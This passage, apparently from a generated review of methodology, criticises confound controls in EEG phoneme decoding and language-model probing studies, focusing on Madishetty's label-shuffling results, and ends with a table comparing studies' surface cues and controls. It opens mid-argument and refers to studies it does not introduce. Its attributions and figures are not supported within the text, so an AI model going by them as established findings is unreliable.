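Madishetty nevertheless concludes that the two-way results have no value as evidence of neural decoding because the baseline is perfect, and treats the eleven-phoneme task as the main evidence. The baseline is perfect on that task too, so by the same reasoning, its results would have no value as evidence either.

In a more informative control from the same study, Madishetty shuffled the labels within each block of trials with the same type of stimulation, like the earlier shuffling within loud and quiet recordings. On the eleven phonemes, the averaged responses scored 0.117 with real labels and 0.128 with shuffled ones, and the signal dynamics scored 0.180 and 0.176. No difference was significant on any task tested. If shuffled labels do just as well, the blocks or the unequal frequencies of the phonemes are enough to explain these scores. Madishetty nevertheless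 takes the controls to confirm that block structure doesn't explain the main result.

Unequal frequencies may also explain why three networks got the same score in the comparison with other networks. On a separate test with three people, each scored 0.857 at using the averaged responses to tell stops from fricatives. That could happen if all three gave the more common answer every time. The AUC would show whether they did, since it is 0.5 for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

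### What each control left open

In the reasoning study, the cue coincides with the label because of how the researchers chose their datasets, and other datasets could separate the two. In the aspiration experiment, the overlap comes from English, so only unusual words can separate the cue from the label. In the EEG study, stimulus identity defines the label, so no choice of items could separate them. The table compares the controls in these cases with those in the rest, and includes the aspiration experiment's confound class.

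| Study | Surface cue | Control | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | Benchmark, identical to the label | Regression | Format or reasoning type, since the regression removes both |
| Kunz and Kuhlmann | Neighbouring words | Probes that name the neighbours | Syntax probes may or may not use them |
| Hall Maudslay and Cotterell | Word meaning | Nonsense words in the test | Probes or models may handle unfamiliar words badly |
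| Braun | Topic and style of the text | Surface classifier, placebo comparison, random selection | A memory signal too weak to detect or equal at all layers |
| Daube and colleagues | Acoustic edges and loudness | Competing encoding models, artificial brain signals | A small contribution from phonemes |
| Gwilliams and colleagues, 2022 | Loudness, pitch and related linguistic features | Regression, then a joint fit of 31 features | Edges and energy in separate frequency bands |
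| Gwilliams and colleagues, 2025 | The same, plus silences between sentences | The same, plus tests on spectrograms and simulations | Responses to particular words |
| Madishetty | Stimulus identity and stimulation block | Stimulus-only classifier, shuffling within blocks | Responses to acoustics, block structure, unequal classes |
| Martin and colleagues | Preceding [s] | Confound class | A combination of [s] and aspiration |
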